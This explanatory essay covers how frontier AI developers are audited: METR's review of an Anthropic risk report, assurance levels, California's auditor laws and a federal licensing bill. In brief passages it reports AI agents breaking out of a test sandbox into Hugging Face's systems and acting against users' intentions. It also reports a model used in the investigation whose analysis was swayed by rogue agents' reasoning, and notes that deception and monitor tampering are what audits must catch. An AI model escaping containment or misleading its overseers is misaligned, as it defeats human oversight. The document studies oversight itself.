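# What effective audits of frontier AI developers require: oversight of auditors, audit capacity, liability rules and incentives

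## What a frontier AI audit is and what it depends on

In a frontier AI audit, experts from outside the company check whether a leading AI developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices are good enough. Unlike the public, the auditors have access to unreleased models, internal test results, records of decisions, and the staff who made those decisions. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The idea comes largely from finance, where an outside accountant examines a company's books and signs an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books.

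Much of the current debate uses the definition of an audit given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Under this definition, auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

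The obvious standard to audit against is the company's own. Several leading developers have written a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company manages the safety and security of its most advanced models (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or enormous economic damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. An auditor can ask whether the company follows its framework, or whether following it would be enough. A company with a weak framework can easily pass the first test. An Illinois bill covered only the first question, while a federal draft included the second, according to Transformer's June 2026 newsletter issue *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.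 Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulation offers few substantive standards for answering the second question.

### The case for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors under public supervision should check how AI companies manage risks, because the people who bear those risks cannot see this for themselves. Publishing more would help only so far, since some details are rightly secret and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. A full description of a safeguard, for example, also helps those who want to break it. Companies cannot simply vouch for themselves, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a firm under pressure to release it. Governments already do some of the checking, but they struggle to hire and keep specialists, and a state that did all the auditing would hold a great deal of power over the industry.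 Brundage and colleagues also argue that while buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless firm can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the same precautions.

Most of this is persuasive, though several of the writers work for organizations that would carry out such audits or sell insurance based on them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the nonprofit he cofounded, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, as an attempt to make frontier auditing "effective and universal". The writers' forecasts of when the harder kinds of audit will be possible deserve more caution than their account of why self-assessment fails.

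In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed environment during a test of their hacking abilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the models had reached the open internet by May 26 and that an internal team had noticed. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Meta reported smaller incidents, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, had already documented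 44 cases in which developers' AI agents acted against their users' intentions. METR was involved in most of the outside scrutiny of 2026.

Calls for evaluators followed quickly. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Trump both backed the idea. Later that month the largest US developers signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes a letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators in favor of standards for the profession, a joint statement supported by nearly 30 countries, and new California laws on who may verify AI systems. The Illinois bill and the federal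 draft already contained mandatory audits in June, but the incidents made the idea more urgent.

### How an audit differs from other testing

When a company tests its own model, it chooses the tests, reads the results and decides what to publish. Insiders usually know the system best and can do excellent work, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did. The Hugging Face episode also shows that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate steps.

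A model evaluation is narrower than an audit, even when an outsider runs it. The evaluator typically gives the model questions or scenarios and analyzes the responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make such results informative beyond the settings of the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a sound finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. For example, an evaluation may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and its public interface secure, but not cover an internal research model with wider permissions, a filter that an engineer loosens the week after the test, or a poorly protected server that holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up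 the trained model. Testing the products on sale would have revealed little about the Hugging Face risk, since an unreleased model did most of the work and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards.

Government testing is independent, but it isn't necessarily an audit either. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around all of a model's refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may well have held, but the public had only OpenAI's word that they did.

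### One audit from start to finish

In spring 2026 METR reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic and published enough about the process for outsiders to follow each step. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that neither the claim nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and that METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

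Access began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the report. It contained an internal review, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could ask Anthropic employees questions in a shared chat channel. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of that report.

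The evidence rested heavily on the survey. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. METR objected that even if all 16 chose it, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Five employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those whose answers implied more risk, which METR thought could push opinions in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries. It also questioned the logic of the argument, because AI that can't replace researchers could still speed up AI development enough to be dangerous.

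METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It based its agreement substantially on its own measurements and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating research in any dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. The exchange also led to a correction of Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording. METR (2026) published both versions on May 8 and recommended the original, so readers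 could see what the auditor had found before the company responded. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to include this kind of exchange, so that the company can correct facts and have its objections recorded.

The arrangement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review altogether, a term that would look strange in finance. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but METR says it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

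### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. The level depends mainly on how much the auditors saw for themselves and how much they took on the company's word. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues from January 2026.

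| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | What can still escape them | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through an outside interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth; safety files, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
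| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; training data; internal safety communications | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

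The important change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, auditors look for error and sloppiness and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. From AAL-3 upward, they try to rule out deception, which means proving that something did not happen, such as a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organizationally feasible. The dates in the table assume heavy investment soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

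Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1, recommend that level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The spring 2026 review looks like another, since it took two months, covered one section of one report, and relied on summaries where the auditors might have wanted the originals. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

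Access has deepened since then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes a METR assessment, published in November, that drew on about 11 weeks of internal Anthropic data and on interviews with employees. METR compared the private and public versions of a company risk report and found that the public one understated how fast development was accelerating. Readers could not have established this from the public version alone. In the same month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised four evaluators access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This resembles AAL-2 in depth but not in breadth, because each evaluator has its own topic and none of the tasks ITPro lists is to judge the company as a whole.

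### What an audit depends on

A trustworthy audit requires good access, auditors who know their subject, and someone who can check their work. Anthropic's report treated automated AI research as an early indicator for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably correct but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so a premise of the whole conclusion went largely unexamined. METR disclosed this, but readers cannot tell when an auditor leaves such a gap undisclosed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, the companies could remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects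 judgments of this kind when it examines the work of those who audit US public companies.

An audit depends on the auditor's independence, and the best-known audit failure involved a lack of it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it and, as Koivula and Tlaie recount, ignored signs of fraud until the company collapsed. AI evaluators can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them, because they need it to give them access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two of the state's bills on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful for this reason.

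A shortage of audit capacity has already distorted an investigation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited in two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, who wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three had a few days in OpenAI's offices to study the behavior of around 1,200 agents. They could not read the records by hand, so, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. One of the three, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

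Liability law affects which systems auditors are willing to examine and what developers gain from an audit. Under negligence rules, a developer that causes harm must pay if it failed to take reasonable care, so an audit can serve as evidence of care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay however careful it was, so an audit protects it mainly by preventing harm. A company could also sue an auditor over an honest finding that lowered its share price. Most auditors are much smaller than the firms they examine, and Brundage and colleagues warn that they may sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which need auditing most. A safe harbor, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions, would ease auditors' fear of being sued. If it is too broad, it creates a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the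 audit covered.

Finally, developers need a reason to agree to an audit and to stay in it when the findings are bad. Participants in METR's pilot study could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. The published report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether any others started and dropped out. Customers can press a developer to accept an audit, but this doesn't work on a developer without customers. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a firm that does not prioritize releasing products at all. A legal duty would reach such firms, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organizations that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum.

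## Who may audit: registration, licensing and accreditation

Anthropic gave METR access to review its risk report, and no official had to approve METR first. Anyone in the United States can still offer to audit an AI developer, but this will soon change in California. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, making California the first state to regulate who may do this work, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring organizations that assess the largest developers to hold a federal license.

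### A register, a license and a credential

A register is a public list that auditors join by submitting their details, paying a fee and accepting some rules of conduct. Anyone can then look up an auditor or complain about it. Registration keeps out firms that are unwilling to be publicly identified with their work. It can also keep out firms that have broken the rules, if the officials in charge are willing to remove them. But registration is poor evidence that an auditor is competent, because the officials mostly check whether the form is complete.

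Under licensing, an auditor must convince an official that it is competent and independent before it may do any audits. Designation involves the same judgment, but firms that aren't designated may still do audits. Both can screen out unqualified auditors if the officials know enough to recognize them. Neither can guarantee that a particular audit is sound, since a firm may win approval because of its best people and then send others to do the audit. A demanding license also reduces the number of auditors, which matters in a field that already has few.

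A professional credential usually belongs to a person. Certified public accountants pass examinations, answer to a licensing board, and keep their credential when they change employers. The credential shows that someone has learned what the profession agrees on, so it is less useful where the profession agrees on little. It also can't show whether the accountant's firm depends on its client.

### California's register

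The first of the two laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run the register, set an annual fee and give each auditor a number to display in its advertising. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website.

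Under AB 1405, an auditor registers by supplying its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, a description of its services and any certifications it holds. It also submits a standard operating procedure that refers to recognized standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. Once registered, it must report significant changes within 90 days and keep its audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. Each report must state the audit's scope, results and limits, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law. AB 1405 also restricts conflicts of interest and bars auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle.

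The agency can investigate an alleged violation, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Neither an accountancy license nor registration is evidence that an auditor understands AI, so the exemption does little to reduce auditors' expertise.

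The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft for roughly this reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told a legislative committee that the bill was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to audits of questionable quality. The objection still applies to the final law, which lets applicants list their certifications but doesn't appear to require any. A supporter at the same hearing compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose signatures let businesses trust each other's financial statements. The comparison makes the register sound stronger than it is, because accountants had examinations and detailed standards behind them. The register should still be useful, because it gives people somewhere to send complaints, and ten years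 of stored reports would let a future regulator learn what bad AI audits look like.

The law may also miss much of the most important work at the frontier. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework is probably covered. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon probably isn't covered, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. An evaluator who ran only such tests might never have to register.

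### State-designated verifiers

The second law, SB 813, allows the same agency to designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a status for those that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. Auditors don't have to apply, and developers don't have to hire an IVO. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

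The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves most of the detail to the agency but sets some minimum contents. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must show how it meets the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency check its statements. In writing those criteria, the agency has to consider at least four things:

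- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and choose suitable methods
- whether it has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Because these all concern the IVO's own conduct, an IVO that worked carefully but still missed a dangerous flaw would not obviously risk its designation.

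Starting one year after its designation, an IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application, and any changes to its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require the reports to include what the IVO found at any developer or how many audits it carried out, so legislators could learn almost nothing about the AI companies from them.

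GovBuddy's text is also unclear about whether organizations that only test models can register as IVOs. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits for others. Yet under a later clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to decide whether a specialist in, say, biological risk can apply without also offering compliance audits. Turning such a specialist away would be odd, since the purpose of designation is to recognize expertise in risk.

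The agency must hold working groups on the criteria, with members who include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, as a general administrative agency cannot be expected to, but they would also be helping to choose who inspects their employers. Drawing them from rival companies offers some protection against this conflict of interest, although the rivals may well all prefer lenient inspectors.

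### The idea of regulatory markets

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of its versions. In an early one, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified at an acceptable level, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. The organizations could have withdrawn certification from a model that fell short, and a certificate would have helped the developer in court. In a later version, a new state commission on AI would have designated the organizations instead. The final law has no commission and no certification of models.

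The early version closely resembled a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialized knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In their scheme, the government decides what regulation should achieve and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which one. Because the regulators compete, they have a reason to invent better and cheaper methods of oversight, whereas a government department usually does not.

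One danger of a regulatory market is that companies will choose the most lenient private regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by overseeing the regulators and revoking the licenses of those that fail to deliver the required results. That works best where results are easy to see. An official who oversees private regulators of workplace safety can count injuries, and if one regulator's clients injure twice as many people as another's, something is probably wrong. An official can't compare AI regulators by counting catastrophes, because the goal is to prevent any from happening. The official has to judge whether a risk was low enough from the same kind of evidence that the private regulator used, and needs much of the same expertise. A regulatory market therefore saves the government less technical work than it first appears to, at least for catastrophic risk.

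### California's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. The agency has until December 1, 2027 to set up the register, 13 months before the deadline in AB 1405. (One passage in the guide on Mondaq gives May 1 for the register, but the order sets the December date.) The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029, so registration will be optional for about a year.

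Both new dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the state, so an auditor waiting to apply could not sue under the order if the agency was late. The later deadlines in the laws themselves would still apply.

The order also told the agency to report by November 16, 2026 on four possible changes to state law. One would place IVOs inside the offices of all large frontier developers for periodic audits. Another would have independent verifiers check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that an IVO considered adequate. The other two concerned an emergency off switch, which an IVO would test regularly, and the reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. These changes would have turned verification from a voluntary option into a central part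 of the state's safety system before the agency had designated any IVOs.

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposal clearly shows the influence of regulatory markets. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise.

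The September order raised the possibility of letting an IVO decide which standards were good enough, but the report gives that decision to the state. This is an improvement, because if each IVO could choose its own standards, a developer could pick the IVO with the easiest ones, and two favorable audits might mean quite different things. However, the state would have to write standards that hardly exist yet, for a technology that changes within months.

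None of this is binding until the Legislature acts. Legislators can propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators adopt the plan, the agency may publish its designation criteria and soon have to replace them with licensing rules.

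### The federal license

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) nationally. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs. Licensed IVOs would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

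An applicant would submit a plan with five parts:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- its procedure for prescribing corrections and checking that the developer makes them
- its way of keeping its methods up to date
- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work

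Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The second requirement is hard to meet because an assessor can discover that a safeguard is weak but can't ensure that the developer repairs it. Read literally, it might exclude every honest applicant. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask whether the plan was reasonable, and panels of experts on particular risks could advise.

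The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail, or have failed, to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless an exception applies.
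- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has not met its duties under the act, which include producing an assessment report at least every six months.

An IVO could lose its license for using obsolete methods, even if adopting them was reasonable at the time. This is harsh but sensible, because tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6, and an assessor who kept using outdated tests could no longer tell a capable model from a dangerous one.

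The bill also provides for a second kind of auditor, who would not need a license. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire a third party each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. That auditor would need only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. The developer would choose the auditor, and no official would have to approve the choice. A lighter requirement makes some sense, because checking whether a company follows its own rules is easier than judging whether the rules are good enough, but a developer could still pick a firm that barely qualified.

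The federal bill could also block California's plans. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and independent verification, and incident reporting. Parts of AB 1405 and SB 813 might survive because those bills mostly regulate auditors, but the November proposal to make developers submit to licensed IVOs probably would not.

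### When a verified model fails

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing their licenses would be their main incentive to be careful. If a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, an IVO could keep its license only by proving that it had identified the flaw in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make that fix, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

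Suppose an IVO verifies a model in January, and in June researchers discover a simple trick that gets the model to help with a biological weapon. The Under Secretary finds the safeguards inadequate. If the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a better filter, which the developer never installed, the IVO keeps its license. If the developer installed the filter and the trick still works, the IVO loses its license because its fix was inadequate. It also loses its license if it missed the weakness, even if no assessor using the best methods available in January would have found it.

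This rule is the bill's version of the penalty that a regulatory market needs, and it gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for flaws and record them. Developers would choose their own IVOs, so without such a penalty, IVOs would gain business by being known as lenient.

It would also encourage some less useful habits. An IVO could protect itself by reporting every weakness it can think of and attaching an expensive remedy to each, which would make the serious ones harder to find. Because the exception helps only an IVO whose advice the developer has ignored, an IVO might prefer to recommend a fix that it expects the developer to reject. The IVO must also give a signed opinion on whether the developer's planned corrections are adequate, within seven days of receiving the developer's response to a report, and an IVO worried about liability would rarely say that they are.

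Admitting a mistake would also be risky for an IVO. It has seven days to file a supplemental report when new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The report can count toward the exception, but if the IVO should have caught the flaw earlier, it is also evidence that the original assessment was deficient. The IVO would then be tempted to blame the change on new capabilities in the model, whether or not they were the cause.

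Immunity from suit would remove one reason for auditors to be cautious, but the revocation rule might still lead some organizations never to apply for a license, or to turn away the developers whose models worry them most.

Much would depend on what counts as failure. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could therefore fail without hurting anyone, and the Under Secretary would not have to wait for a disaster. But two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards because they disagreed about the model's expected benefits. After an incident,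 an official will also tend to think the risk had been obvious.

A better rule would be to investigate when a model fails, and to revoke the IVO's license only if a competent assessor using the methods available at the time would have found the flaw. This would keep most of the pressure on careless IVOs without punishing unlucky ones. It would also be easier to enforce, because if there were only two or three licensed IVOs, an Under Secretary might hesitate to close one over a mistake the others would have made too.

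### Should the government do the reviewing?

The alternative is for the government to review frontier models itself. A public reviewer doesn't compete for clients and has no license to lose. It can also see classified information about weapons and foreign threats that may be closed to a private firm. Car safety offers a precedent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Car buyers therefore don't have to rely on an inspector chosen by the manufacturer.

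The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department division that tests new AI models for safety, would be the natural federal body for this work, but it is in poor condition. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun to take part informally in supervising the center, and critics worry that its findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

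Political pressure of this kind is the strongest objection to relying on the government alone. A public auditor may go easy on a company because the president wants the industry to grow, just as a private one may do so to keep the company's business. But CAISI's troubles also raise doubts about the licensing schemes, because an office that can't keep a director or publish its own tests would struggle to judge whether an applicant's methods were adequate. If private auditors are licensed, officials have less testing to do, but they still need to understand the tests.

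In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues use case studies of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to ask who should audit which parts of advanced AI. They find that a good division of audits between public and private bodies depends on conditions in each industry, above all how severe the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. AI scores high on all three, so they want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, which are routine in other industries, as well as tests that only query a model from outside.

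Stein, Gandhi and colleagues also estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. The nine cases can show which arrangements occurred under which conditions, but they are weaker evidence that the arrangements made those industries safe. AI models also change faster than reactors or drugs, so a public reviewer would have to repeat its work far more often.

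Practice in 2026 has been almost the opposite. Private evaluators have had the deepest reported access, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a much larger budget than CAISSI, could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would partly combine private and government auditing. Private IVOs would do the regular assessments, but the Under Secretary could order an extra one to check their findings, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted reports and supporting evidence. This arrangement seems the most promising, provided the government has people who can read that evidence critically.

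### Accreditation by level and subject

Under both California's designation and the proposed federal license, an organization is either qualified or not. That is not very informative, because frontier auditing covers so many subjects. METR, for example, knows autonomous AI agents far better than biological weapons, and a single qualification would not show a developer or regulator that difference.

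An accreditation program could certify organizations separately for each specialty, such as biological risk, the security of model weights, loss of control or corporate governance. It could also have tiers matching the four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. A small laboratory might then qualify to give limited assurance on biological risk alone, while a larger firm might qualify to lead a full audit and hire the laboratory for the biological risk portion. The FRONTIER Act already allows such subcontracting and keeps the lead IVO responsible for the whole assessment. It would also have the Under Secretary look at the qualifications of each applicant's staff. Accreditation by specialty would let officials check those qualifications more quickly and let small expert groups enter the field without claiming to cover all of it.

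The lower tiers could start soon, because a panel could examine the limited audits that already exist. The upper tiers would have to wait until there was finished work to base an examination on. Finding examiners would be harder, because only a few dozen people may know enough about a given specialty to judge others in it, and most of them work for AI developers or for the organizations that would be applying. A program could borrow examiners from government laboratories and universities, publish its reasons for each decision, and let every accreditation expire after a year or two so that early mistakes and outdated methods did not last.

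## Audit standards and inspection of auditors' work

Accreditation can show that an auditor knows its subject, but the auditor also needs a standard to measure the developer against, and someone has to check whether the finished audit supports its conclusion. Frontier AI auditing has very few detailed standards and very little inspection of auditors' work. Financial auditing has both, though it added full-time inspectors only after a series of scandals.

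### Following a framework and judging it

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. An auditor checking compliance finds out whether the company tested the final version of the model, what it scored, and whether engineers switched the safeguards on. The auditor should be able to establish all of this from the company's records, and two careful auditors will seldom disagree. An auditor judging adequacy has to ask whether the test measures anything that matters, why the threshold is 60%, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person.

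The FRONTIER Act gives these jobs to different auditors. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a compliance auditor reports each year whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must follow "generally accepted" approaches to auditing. Decades of written standards define that phrase in accounting, but nobody has yet written equivalent standards for frontier AI.

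Compliance audits would still catch a company that skipped a promised test to meet a deadline. But they reward vagueness, because a company that promises only to "consider" outside testing can hardly break its promise. The bill tries to limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. However, most of the topics it lists call for a description of how the company does something, such as identifying risk thresholds, and the bill doesn't say where any threshold should be. Unless the Under Secretary adds numbers, a framework could cover every listed topic and still be weak.

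### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The licensed IVOs have to judge adequacy by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. A model passes if B > p × H, where B is the value of the expected benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm the catastrophe would do.

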